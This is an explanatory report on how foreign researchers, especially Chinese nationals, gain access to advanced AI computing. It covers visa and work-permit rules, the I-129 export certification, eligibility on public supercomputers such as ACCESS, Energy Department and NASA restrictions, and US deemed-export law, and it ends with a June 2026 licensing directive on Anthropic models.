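Some countries let accomplished people apply without a sponsoring employer. Singapore's Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass lasts five years and is open to people who earn at least S$30,000 a month or have outstanding achievements. Holders can start companies and work for several at once. Japan's J-Find programme gives recent graduates of highly ranked universities up to two years to look for work or prepare a business. Malaysia's Residence Pass-Talent lets experienced foreign professionals already working there stay for up to ten years and change jobs freely. China is competing for the same people and has introduced a visa for scientists, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

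The American O-1 visa is for people of extraordinary ability, and its O-1A version covers science and business, but an employer or agent must still file the petition. It has no quota, lasts up to three years and can be extended, usually by a year at a time. A researcher with a strong enough record can apply for permanent residence without an employer's sponsorship. Unlike a work visa, permanent residence also exempts the holder from the deemed-export rule.

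When a visa doesn't require an employer, officials have no employer whose ownership they can check. A Chinese researcher with Singapore's pass could found a company there and rent chips in its name. If the company had no Chinese parent and was headquartered in Singapore, BIS's owner test would not catch it, even if the founder privately planned to send the results to a friend's firm in Shenzhen. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the pass this way. The salary requirement alone makes it a more expensive way to hide a Chinese connection than registering a company through local directors, as the hard-drive engineers' employer did.

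### Student and exchange visas

Students come on visas that allow study and limited work. Visiting researchers in the United States often hold a J-1 exchange visa instead. The host university, or another organisation approved by the State Department, usually sponsors the visit, and the researcher then applies for the visa. Research scholars can stay for up to five years and do the research or teaching described in their programme. A J-1 can therefore give a visitor years of access to a laboratory's computers without an H-1B petition, a lottery or the proposed fee.

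American consular officers can ask students and exchange visitors about their field, and can refuse any temporary visa to someone they have reason to believe is coming to break export laws. A proclamation of May 2020 suspended entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of turning civilian technology to military use. Both measures concern what a person might learn and take away, or whom that person has worked for, and neither sets a limit on computing.

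| Permit | Who applies | Work allowed | Length | Question about technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Employment Pass | Employer | Sponsored job | Usually two years, then three; five for some technology jobs | No eligibility criterion |
| Malaysia Employment Pass | Employer | Sponsored job | Depends on salary; up to ten years in total for the better paid | No eligibility criterion |
| Japan Intra-company Transferee | Receiving office, or the worker | Specialist work at the group's Japanese office | Up to five years, renewable | No eligibility criterion |
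| Japan Highly Skilled Professional | Worker or host organisation | Work for a named organisation, and related business | Five years, renewable | No eligibility criterion |
| US H-1B | Employer | Sponsored skilled job | Three years, normally up to six | Employer's export certification |
| US L-1 | Employer | Work for the same group | Up to five or seven years | Employer's export certification |
| US O-1 | Employer or agent | Work in the holder's field for the petitioner | Up to three years, then extensions | Export certification for O-1A |
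| US J-1 research scholar | Researcher, with an approved sponsor | Research or teaching in the programme | Up to five years | No employer's certification; consular screening |

### The export certification on Form I-129

An employer that wants to bring in an H-1B, L-1 or O-1 worker files a petition with USCIS on Form I-129. Part 6 of the form, which covers export controls, dates from a revision of November 2010 and became compulsory on 20 February 2011. According to a fact sheet from BIS and DDTC, the State Department office that controls exports of military technology, the employer must review the export regulations. It must then certify either that it needs no licence to release technology to the worker, or that it needs one and will withhold the technology until it has the licence or another authorisation.

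The requirement exists because showing controlled technology to a foreign worker can be a deemed export. Part 6 makes the employer consider, before the worker arrives, whether other rules require it to get a licence. If the employer gets this wrong, there is a signed statement on record.

The employer itself judges whether a licence is necessary. At the University of Arizona, a department fills in a questionnaire before the university certifies anything. This questionnaire, the *I-129 Export Control Checklist* (2025), includes questions about whether the work relates to space, missiles or biological and chemical weapons, whether the research sponsor restricts foreign nationals, and whether the applicant will have access to technology or encryption code controlled under the EAR. If any answer is "yes", the form goes to the export-control office. If every answer is "no", the department selects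 the option stating that no licence is necessary.

Most employers can presumably do the same. The form's original instructions, which the law firm Baker Donelson reproduces, estimated that the licence requirement would affect only a small share of petitioners.

Part 6 applies to H-1B, L-1 and O-1A petitions, and to the H-1B1, a similar visa for citizens of Chile and Singapore. It does not cover J-1 scholars, students or business visitors. A university that hosts a Chinese scholar on a J-1 may need the same licence as one that hires the scholar on an H-1B, but the host university does not have to certify that it has checked whether it needs one.

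A larger omission is that the certification does not cover computing time. It covers the release of "technology or technical data", such as chip designs or unpublished source code, and a researcher may train models on thousands of advanced chips without ever seeing any. The employer can then truthfully certify that it needs no licence, and USCIS does not learn how much computing the researcher will use or who will receive the model. If a new project later involves controlled technology, the employer must still obey the export rules, but it does not have to complete Part 6 again until it files another petition.

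The USCIS form does not apply to postings outside the United States, so a Chinese group that posts an engineer to Kuala Lumpur files nothing with the agency.

### Mei's move from Beijing to Singapore

Suppose Mei, the Chinese researcher who trains a language model on rented chips in Malaysia, began her career at the group's Beijing headquarters. She is 30, has worked there for three years, and is moving to the Singapore subsidiary on a salary of S$18,000 a month.

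Mei does not have to pass COMPASS because she is transferring within the group as a specialist. She needs only the minimum salary for her age, which is S$7,223 a month, or S$7,750 if the company applies after the new year. She earns more than twice either figure.

If the subsidiary had hired Mei from another company, she would have needed the 40 points. If it employs 40 professionals, 30% of them Chinese, and has few local staff for its sector, it would add nothing to her score. A salary in the top tenth for her sector would earn her 20 points, and a degree from a top-tier university would bring her to exactly 40. With an ordinary degree she would have 30 and fail, unless her job were on the shortage list. The result depends heavily on where she studied and who her colleagues are, and it would be the same for a job running the company's payroll.

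After the move, Mei lives in Singapore and can visit the Malaysian data centre in an afternoon. The subsidiary becomes her employer of record (the company that legally employs her and runs her payroll), and her right to stay in Singapore depends on her job.

Mei's move changes very little about how the export rules apply to the chips. She is still a Chinese citizen, and an Employment Pass gives her neither a new citizenship nor permanent residence, the two kinds of status that can change a person's country under the deemed-export rule. The subsidiary's ultimate parent is still in Beijing, so BIS's rules apply to the subsidiary and the data centre as they did before she arrived. She could have used the same machines from her old desk under the same lease.

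If she later moved to a Singaporean-owned company, her work would fall outside the owner test. The permit would have helped her get that job, but changing employers would matter far more than relocating.

A company cannot rely on moving its headquarters either. Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. Ang reports that Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026 because Manus still had operations in China. Ang also reports that in June the US government barred non-US individuals from using Anthropic's Mythos model. That restriction would have applied to Mei in either Singapore or Beijing.

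### Whether people move for the computing

There is very little public evidence that researchers seek visas to gain access to computing. None of the well-documented leases involves a named researcher known to have obtained a visa or work permit in order to use the chips. Immigration authorities have little reason to record this motive, so even a common practice might not appear in their figures.

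Companies and their suppliers describe more ordinary motives. Ang found Chinese companies using Singapore as a first step towards foreign customers, and Manus wanted foreign capital and less scrutiny from Western regulators. Gunja Gargeshwari, the chief revenue officer of the data company Bright Data, told Ang that some Chinese customers open offices there because their researchers cannot leave China without telling the government. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that some of these offices exist to employ people already outside China and so would need to transfer few staff from Beijing.

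Computing influences which jobs researchers take. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told The Information in July 2025 that AI recruits wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. But he was describing rich laboratories competing for staff, where pay, colleagues and computing tend to come together. A researcher who moves from Beijing to California for such a job gains all three and may also want to live somewhere freer, so visa records cannot separate computing from the other reasons for the move.

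Computing is a more plausible reason to move abroad for some researchers than for others. A Chinese company that leases computing abroad can give its staff access from China, so it has little need to move them. A doctoral student or an engineer at a small firm has no such lease, and may be able to use a large cluster only by joining an organisation that has one. If computing draws many people abroad, most are probably joining foreign universities and companies rather than working overseas for Chinese ones.

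The November 2026 rule could be used to test whether engineers move to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore mainly for the chips. If they do, permit applications from those subsidiaries should fall as their leases become harder to keep, while applications from other technology companies hold steady. This comparison would require permit figures broken down by the employer's ultimate parent.

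## University posts, joint laboratories and public supercomputers

A researcher who joins a university can usually use its computers. Universities and governments mostly provide this computing free to people at eligible institutions, based on a research proposal. A visiting scholar or doctoral student can therefore use chips that a former employer in Beijing could not buy. Normally a principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for a project, applies for machine time and then names the people who will share it.

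ACCESS, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), provides free time on supercomputers at universities and other centres. It is one of the best-documented public systems. Its executive council's published minutes show how it dealt with foreign users in 2025 and 2026, at times week by week.

### From application to login on ACCESS

Suppose a professor at an American university wants to train a small language model with a doctoral student and a colleague in Munich. Under the allocation policies of ACCESS and the changes its council made in 2026, they would go through these steps:

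1. The professor registers with a university email address. Since September 2025 the address has had to match the institution the user claims, which rules out Gmail and Yahoo, according to ACCESS's *Important update* (2025).
2. The professor requests an allocation. The leader must be a researcher or educator based in the United States, at graduate-student level or above. Larger requests face closer review. If another funding body has already judged the science, the reviewers look only at the methods, the plan and the efficient use of the machines.
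3. ACCESS awards credits, which the professor exchanges for time on a particular machine. The centre that runs the machine can approve, reduce or refuse the exchange. Most projects receive half their credits at the start and the rest after a progress report.
4. The professor adds the other two. The student is a simple case. For the colleague in Munich, the professor must give a name, email address, affiliation and reason, and ACCESS staff decide. Before the 2026 changes, the professor could add a foreign collaborator directly. ACCESS's minutes of 21 July 2026 set the end of that month as the target for starting the new process.
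5. The centre makes its own check and opens an account on the machine. All three can then log in over the internet, upload code and data, and submit jobs.

ACCESS policies expressly allow collaborators outside the United States, but a principal investigator may not act as a proxy for a foreign researcher, and American researchers must make a substantive intellectual contribution to any project with foreign components. Companies can apply, but they must be prepared to publish the work, so a firm could not honestly use ACCESS to develop a secret product.

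An academic account provides little computing by commercial standards. A project that ran 32 chips continuously, each as fast as those Reflection used, would need more than 11 years to repeat Beam's pretraining. Such an account cannot replace a lease like ByteDance's, but it may be enough to adjust an existing model, test a new training method or run a physics simulation. Some military research needs no more computing than that.

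### What a visiting post or joint project brings with it

Visiting researchers are hard for ACCESS to classify. In ACCESS's minutes of 3 March 2026, one council member asked how the programme should treat someone who has a University of Illinois account "but is actually an international user". Another said that many international people keep an Illinois address for a long time, and a third called this a known risk. The council noted a working definition of "exclusively international", which seems to exclude anyone who also has an American affiliation.

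If Mei, the Chinese researcher from the earlier examples, left her company for a one-year post at Illinois, she would be a US-based researcher with a matching email address, so she could join a project as a domestic user and might be able to lead one. When she returned to Beijing, she would no longer qualify, but ACCESS might not find out until the project's next annual review. The council noted that it would need to identify people who move from an American institution to a foreign one.

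In a joint laboratory, access depends on which partner owns the machine and whether its staff will open accounts for the other partner's researchers. Overseas campuses of American universities are a similar arrangement, and ACCESS requires researchers there to have collaborators in the United States, one of whom should normally lead the project. Co-authorship provides access less reliably. The principal investigator can request an account for a co-author abroad, but many co-authors only contribute ideas or text and never log in.

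Science gateways are web portals that run jobs on a supercomputer for their users, often through one shared account. According to ACCESS's minutes of 24 February 2026, a cybersecurity specialist warned that some gateways may be unable to report exactly who is using them. The council left gateways out of the new checks for the time being because their users have no direct access to the machines. That is sensible if the worry is hacking, but less convincing if the worry is computing power, since jobs sent through a gateway run on the same chips.

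### Who may lead and who may join elsewhere

Most public systems apply a similar test to the project's leader. The NAIRR pilot, an NSF-led programme that pools public and donated computing for AI research, takes proposals from US-based researchers and educators. Britain's AI Research Resource requires a project leader at a British organisation, and Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre awards project time to leaders at institutions in Singapore. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, admits users who live or are established in an EU country or a country associated with the relevant EU programmes. Australia's national merit scheme requires the chief investigator to be employed at an Australian university or research institution, according to Pawsey's *Allocation Schemes and Eligibility*.

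These tests concern where people work or live. A Chinese citizen with a post in Bristol or Perth can lead a project there, but British citizenship does not qualify someone employed only in Shenzhen. Individual centres may add restrictions on particular countries, as ACCESS warns its users.

The rules for joining a project tend to be looser, because the leader vouches for the team. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's policy allows any principal investigator to approve "sponsored users" to help with the research.

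Some American systems accept project leaders from abroad. Chameleon, a cloud for academic research, is open to a limited number of principal investigators at foreign research institutions (*PI eligibility*). The US Energy Department's INCITE programme, which awards time on the country's largest scientific supercomputers, has long taken proposals from researchers outside the United States, although foreign users need the laboratory's approval before they get an account. The largest public machines have therefore been more open to foreign project leaders than ACCESS, although ACCESS has attracted more criticism over its logins.

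### The dispute over Chinese logins on ACCESS

In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked NSF to cut off every Chinese organisation from ACCESS. He wrote that Chinese organisations on US restricted lists had "obtained approved access and login credentials" (House Select Committee on China, 2026). He named the military's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to China's arms industry. He also pointed out that one ACCESS machine, at Texas A&M University, contains Nvidia's restricted H100 chips.

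The evidence in the letter was a list of institutions on the ACCESS login page. A reporter who searched the page for "China" also found dozens of Chinese institutions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* (2026). But the page lists identity providers, which are institutions whose login systems can confirm who a person is. An institution can appear there even if none of its members has an ACCESS project or any machine time. The committee seems to have recognised this, because it also asked NSF which Chinese organisations had actually received computing and for which projects.

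ACCESS's minutes of 30 September 2025, more than three months before Moolenaar's letter, record that it had removed eight users for ties to institutions on the Entity List. The minutes do not state the users' nationalities or what, if anything, they had run. On the same day, NSF told the centres to keep out anyone associated with the Entity List or three other lists, which cover Chinese military companies and foreign institutions that worry the Defense Department. NSF said this guidance balanced national security with "the need to ensure continued international collaborations".

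NSF and the universities could therefore reply that some screening was already under way, that an American researcher had to lead each project, and that the work was meant for publication. But the eight accounts existed until somebody checked, and a user who promises to publish can still run something else. ACCESS staff also recalled that some people had gained entry through a special approval or appeal process involving Oak Ridge, an Energy Department laboratory. NSF asked for details, according to ACCESS's minutes of 26 January 2026.

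On 19 February NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to produce a plan for much tighter control of international users. Principal investigators would have to declare every international user, justify each one, attest that they were eligible and recertify them every year. ACCESS would send NSF a list of these users every six months. The policy applied to all foreign users, whereas the earlier concern had been with particular countries.

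According to the March minutes, one member said that ACCESS could immediately disable more than 700 international users, from any country, and asked whether that was good user support. About 1,300 people who had run jobs in the past year had Gmail, Hotmail, AOL or Yahoo addresses, some of them presumably Americans who had never updated their profiles. Other members thought the programme could not defend itself in a newspaper if it waited for an annual check. The council voted to remove people without institutional addresses immediately. Two weeks later, ACCESS's minutes of 17 March 2026 described a gentler procedure, in which users would receive an email, a week's grace and a reminder before their accounts closed.

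NSF later ended the accounts of "a number of ineligible users", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026). Because the committee does not give the number, outsiders cannot tell whether Moolenaar had found a large leak or a handful of accounts like the eight ACCESS had already closed. No public evidence shows that a Chinese military university trained a model on an ACCESS machine.

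NSF has since moved from restricting accounts to restricting collaboration. In July 2026 it announced that researchers could not use its money for work with organisations on certain restricted lists, and ACCESS expected the policy to apply from 1 October. The policy also bars senior staff on NSF awards from holding posts at those organisations, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). The law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF policy on collaborations with restricted entities raises significant compliance risks* that a university that violates the policy may face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act. This risk gives cautious administrators a reason to refuse projects that the rules would allow.

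### Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories

The US Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, which hold some of the largest supercomputers in the world. In June 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to the energy secretary, Chris Wright, to object to the number of Chinese nationals who work at or visit the laboratories. According to their letter, Chinese nationals used the laboratories' user facilities "more than 5,000" times in fiscal year 2025 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). This figure includes both in-person and remote use, so it is not a count of visits.

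Other figures also measure different things. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports a number for fiscal 2024 that senators had quoted in an earlier letter. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026), from the conservative Washington Free Beacon, gives totals for previous years.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
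| About 1,900 | Short-term visits by Chinese nationals | Fiscal 2025 | Cotton and Lee's letter |
| About 1,300 | Long-term research assignments of Chinese nationals | Fiscal 2025 | Cotton and Lee's letter |
| About 2,100 | Chinese nationals in formal employment | Fiscal 2025 | Cotton and Lee's letter |
| More than 5,000 | Uses of laboratory user facilities by Chinese nationals, in person or remote | Fiscal 2025 | Cotton and Lee's letter |
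| 3,200 | Chinese nationals approved for laboratory sites and projects | Fiscal 2024 | MeriTalk |
| More than 8,000 | Chinese and Russian citizens granted access to premises, information or technology | Fiscal 2023 | Washington Free Beacon |
| 28,028 | Chinese nationals who visited the laboratories | September 2021 to August 2024 | Washington Free Beacon |

None of these figures is a count of computing accounts. User facilities include X-ray and neutron sources as well as supercomputers, and a remote user may be a chemist who mailed a sample to the laboratory and downloaded the measurements. One person can also use a facility many times. Conversely, a laboratory employee may have a supercomputer account without appearing in the visitor figures. Cotton and Lee say the department itself found that thousands of users work remotely with limited oversight, but they do not say how many of them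 are Chinese or how many use supercomputers.

The figures also provide little evidence of a trend. Short visits and long assignments totaled about 3,200 in fiscal 2025, the same as in fiscal 2024, so access may have held steady. The older totals are higher but cover different groups or periods.

Computing became part of the argument in January 2026, when Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators asked Wright to ban Chinese nationals from the laboratories. Their main concern was the Genesis Mission, a plan to link the laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform for research. *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*, from the Office of Senator James Lankford, presents the mission as a way to win the AI race with China. From that viewpoint, a Chinese employee who helps build the platform is a greater concern than a visitor who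 uses a few hours of its computing time.

Cotton and Lee had already proposed a remedy in March 2025, the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act. Representative Pat Harrigan drafted a House version in July 2026, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the laboratories and end any access they already have. American permanent residents would be exempt. The energy secretary could make an exception after consulting counterintelligence officials and certifying that the benefits outweighed the risks, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days.

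The bill covers access to a laboratory's "premises, information, or technology". It does not mention supercomputers, but this wording is probably broad enough to include logging in to one remotely. The bill would apply equally to an astronomer on a two-day visit and an engineer on the Genesis Mission. Either could seek an exception, which would require a personal certification from the energy secretary. A laboratory with hundreds of Chinese researchers would probably lose most of those who are not permanent residents.

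The bill's sponsors say Democrats on the Senate energy committee are blocking it (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). The Washington Free Beacon's prediction of broad bipartisan support looks optimistic.

Defenders of the present system can note that the Energy Department already reviews foreign nationals before they access unclassified sites and information. Since April 2025, a separate law has also barred Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless they have a waiver. Much of the remaining dispute concerns unclassified research intended for publication, and American export rules generally do not control the results of such "fundamental research". That argument is strong for a paper on battery chemistry, which Chinese scientists will be able to read anyway, but weaker for supercomputer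 time, because reading a paper does not give them use of the machine.

A House report of December 2025 identified more than 4,300 papers, published over two years, on which scientists funded by the Energy Department had worked with Chinese researchers. About half involved people with ties to China's military or defence industry, which is a serious finding about whom these scientists work with. The counts are weak evidence about access to computing, because co-authorship does not show whose machine the authors used or who could log in.

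### NASA's exclusion of Chinese nationals

NASA has gone further than the Energy Department. On 5 September 2025 it shut Chinese citizens out of its programmes, even those with valid American visas. They lost access to its buildings, video calls and supercomputers, according to *Trump admin escalates space race with China*, by CNN's Freedman and Wattles. NASA's press secretary confirmed that the restrictions covered "our facilities, materials, and network", RTHK's *Nasa blocks Chinese citizens from space programmes* (2025) reports. Chinese citizens could previously contribute as contractors or students, but not as staff.

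NASA said the change affected fewer than 100 people, but two people at the agency told CNN that it affected hundreds. They might have counted differently, for example if NASA left out university researchers who work on its grants. Neither side explained its figure.

For access to NASA's own systems, the exclusion replaced a test of institutional affiliation with a test of nationality. For years Congress had restricted NASA's funding of joint work with China, and universities read that rule as a limit on institutions. Northwestern University's *NASA compliance updates* told staff that a Chinese graduate student enrolled there could work on a NASA-funded project, provided the student had no affiliation with a Chinese university. The difficulty arose with an American who held a faculty post in China. Under the new policy, the Northwestern student loses access to NASA's systems because of nationality,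 while an American is not excluded on that ground.

NASA gave no public example of misuse. When CNN asked the reason for the restrictions, the press office sent a clip of the acting administrator, Sean Duffy, saying that China was not going to the Moon with good intentions. His remark does not explain why a climate scientist should lose a supercomputer account, though it may explain why NASA wants to protect its lunar programme. CNN's sources said the restrictions disrupted NASA's own research and could damage the careers of younger Chinese scientists. Climate researchers depend heavily on simulation, so for some of them losing computing may matter more than losing access to the building.

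### KAUST and the fear of losing American chips

An American university that admits the wrong user risks its funding, and a university in a country that needs US licences for advanced chips also risks its chip supply. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), in Saudi Arabia, faced this risk in 2023, when it was acquiring about 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips, many of them for its Shaheen III supercomputer.

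Researchers at KAUST worked with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data on AceGPT, an Arabic language model. In October 2023 the Financial Times reported that some people at KAUST feared the university would lose access to American chips because of such ties. Later that month BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and many other countries, which would let American officials consider a buyer's Chinese partners before approving a shipment.

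The US government has since become more willing to allow chip sales to Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, provided it met security and reporting requirements. That approval went to a company, so it does not show how officials regard a university with Chinese research partners. BIS keeps individual licence decisions confidential, and it is not publicly known whether AceGPT ever counted against KAUST.

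The collaboration had an ordinary academic justification. Arabic speakers had few good language models, the Shenzhen teams had relevant skills, and the partners released AceGPT's weights publicly. The model itself gave the Chinese side little it could not have got from that release. American officials had more reason to worry about Shaheen III, because a partner with an account on the supercomputer could train other models without publishing them.

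## When a foreign researcher's access counts as an export

An account on a supercomputer such as Shaheen III lets a foreign researcher use chips that institutions in their own country may be unable to buy. Under American law, opening that account is not normally an export, because the rule depends on what the researcher learns rather than how much computing they use. Showing the same researcher a confidential chip design can be an export, even if the file never leaves the room.

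### The deemed-export rule

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013, justify the rule on the grounds that people disclose sensitive know-how most effectively when they work side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

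"Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce, use or maintain a product, such as a circuit design or a manufacturing recipe, but not the product itself. Source code is a program in the form programmers write and read. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the translated form that a computer runs.

BIS recognises two ways to release technology or source code. A foreign person can inspect something that reveals it, or somebody can pass it on in speech or writing. An engineer who walks through a chip factory receives a release only if she can learn controlled information from what she sees. The present wording comes from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). BIS explained at the time that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release and that "theoretical or potential access" is not one either, according to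 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

Sharing a password or decryption key also requires the same authorisation as sharing the technology it protects, if the person sharing it knows that the recipient will use it to obtain that technology without a required licence. Holding a properly encrypted file without the key is not a release.

According to BIS's FAQs, an employer needs a licence to release technology to a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to that person's home country. A company may therefore be free to show a file to a British engineer but need a licence to show it to a Chinese colleague. It may still hire both, because the EAR do not regulate employment.

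### Which nationality counts

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not an American citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee (definition reproduced by CustomsMobile). The term therefore covers students, tourists and visiting scholars from abroad.

Permanent residents are exempt because Congress left them out of the definition. BIS gives no policy reason in its FAQs. A plausible one is that people who have settled in the United States have their strongest ties there. When someone's status is unclear, BIS also looks for where their strongest ties are, examining family, professional, financial and employment ties. The exemption lets a Chinese citizen with a green card read a controlled design in California, but emailing it to Beijing would still be an ordinary export.

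For everyone else, BIS treats a disclosure as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. It gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of Britain. Disclosures to that person count as exports to Britain, even during a visit to Germany or the United States. If the same person becomes a British citizen and keeps Indian citizenship, disclosures still count as exports to Britain because the British citizenship is more recent.

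Mei, the Chinese researcher on a Singapore work permit, counts as Chinese. If she became a permanent resident of Singapore, she would count as Singaporean from that day, even though her passport, her relatives and her employer's parent company in Beijing would stay the same.

The rules for military technology are stricter. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, they count every country where a person has ever held citizenship, as well as any country of permanent residence. An engineer who was born a Chinese citizen and later became Canadian counts only as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Chinese under the military rules.

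Whether sharing technology with a foreign researcher requires a licence can depend more on the researcher's employer than on their nationality. BIS's FAQs give the example of two Indians, one who used to work for an organisation on the Entity List and one who is on sabbatical from it. An American company that hires the former employee needs a licence only for technology that it would need a licence to send to India. BIS treats a disclosure to the man on sabbatical as a disclosure to his employer, so sharing technology with him requires a licence even if it could normally be sent to India without one. By the same reasoning, a visiting scholar on leave from a listed Chinese university would be harder to host than one who had resigned from it.

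### Disclosures in other countries

The rule also applies to American technology abroad. BIS's *Deemed exports* gives the example of a firm in country A that receives controlled technology from an American exporter and wants to show it to an employee from country B. The firm must first obtain any licence it would need to send the technology to country B. Showing the technology to the employee is called a deemed reexport.

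If a Singaporean chip designer that lawfully held American designs hired Mei, it would have to consider whether it could send those designs to China. Several exceptions ease this requirement. One covers permanent employees who are nationals only of countries in Group A:5, a list of close American partners. Another can cover employees from elsewhere, including China, if the firm guards against diversion and meets one of several further conditions, such as screening the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries in Group D:5.

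BIS states in this exception that nationality does not by itself prohibit access. But an employee with substantive contacts in those countries is presumed to be a diversion risk unless BIS decides otherwise. Such contacts include regular travel there, a home there, and recent or continuing contact with their nationals. Read literally, that would include an annual visit or a weekly call to parents in Shanghai. Most Chinese citizens would probably have to overcome the presumption, while a French colleague who often visited Beijing could qualify under the A:5 exception without the same screening.

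### The fundamental research exclusion

University researchers rarely need deemed-export licences for their own findings. Under the EAR, fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. The regulations do not cover technology or software that results from this research if the researchers intend to publish it. This exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but not if the sponsor has a general veto over publication.

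Berkeley Lab, an Energy Department laboratory, warns its staff that they can also lose the exclusion by accepting limits on the citizenship of the research team. But under the EAR, the results of government-funded research can still qualify for the exclusion if the government itself limits foreign participation, provided the researchers comply with those limits and remain free to publish.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. If a chip company lends a university a confidential design, the design stays controlled even though the resulting paper will be public. AI companies can rarely rely on the exclusion, because results that a developer decides to keep secret become subject to the EAR again.

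### Using a chip without learning how to make it

The control list has one entry for advanced chips and another for the technology to develop or produce them. A researcher who runs a job receives neither:

1. The researcher uploads a program and data, which normally belong to the researcher's own team.
2. The chip carries out the operations in the program. It stays in the data centre.
3. The machine returns the results, such as a set of weights and a record of the model's errors during training.
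4. Nothing in those results reveals how the chip's circuits are laid out or how the factory made them, so no release of chip technology has occurred.

Whether a foreign researcher's access counts as an export does not depend on how many chips the researcher uses. BIS has treated rented computing as a service since a 2009 opinion. The deemed-export rule therefore does little to limit access to computing power, which is American officials' main worry about Chinese leases abroad.

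Suppose Mei moves to an American employer on a temporary visa. Her position depends on what the employer gives her:

| What Mei can use | Is there a release? | Does the employer need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A login, with which she trains a model | No | Not under the deemed-export rule |
| Confidential design files for an advanced chip | Yes, once she reads them | Yes, if the files are controlled for China and no exemption applies |
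| Controlled source code | Yes, once she reads it | Yes, on the same conditions |
| A system from which she could copy a secret model's weights | Probably, once she opens or copies them | Not normally, unless BIS has told the employer otherwise |

Reading the design files on a screen counts as a release, even if she doesn't download them. If the employer encrypted the files and withheld the key, she could maintain the storage system without receiving a release. Some of BIS's licence requirements exempt deemed exports, so the employer has to check the rules for the particular design. A technician who repairs the cluster using the manufacturer's confidential manuals might also receive controlled technology, but a programming guide that anyone can download is outside the EAR.

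Controlled source code is a limited problem for AI researchers, because much of the code they use is public and code they write for publication can qualify as fundamental research. The rule matters more when a project uses confidential code for encryption, chip design or military equipment. Mei could run the compiled version of such a program in the United States without a deemed export, but sending it to Beijing would still be an export.

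Model weights are the hardest case. Like object code, they are not readable in the way source code is. But Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls them "the actual technology item itself" (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), and according to Harvard Law Review, direct access to them is probably a release. BIS took a similar view in January 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of certain advanced models in a new technology category, 4E091. BIS also claimed authority over weights that developers produced abroad on controlled chips, so a Chinese firm that trained a sufficiently advanced model in Malaysia would have needed to consider American law before moving it to China.

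BIS never enforced the rule, though its published copy of the EAR still contained the control on weights in April 2026. When the government restricted a model that June, it used a different legal authority.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil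 and criminal penalties.

This kind of document is called an "is informed" letter. It lets BIS immediately and privately impose a licence requirement on one company, without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one so broadly.

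Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review. One was a section of the EAR on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other was a power in the 2018 statute to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert quoted in the Miami Herald said the department had never used that power before. The first ground is a poor fit for users such as a British hospital's software team, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second is broader, but it still requires something that counts as an export.

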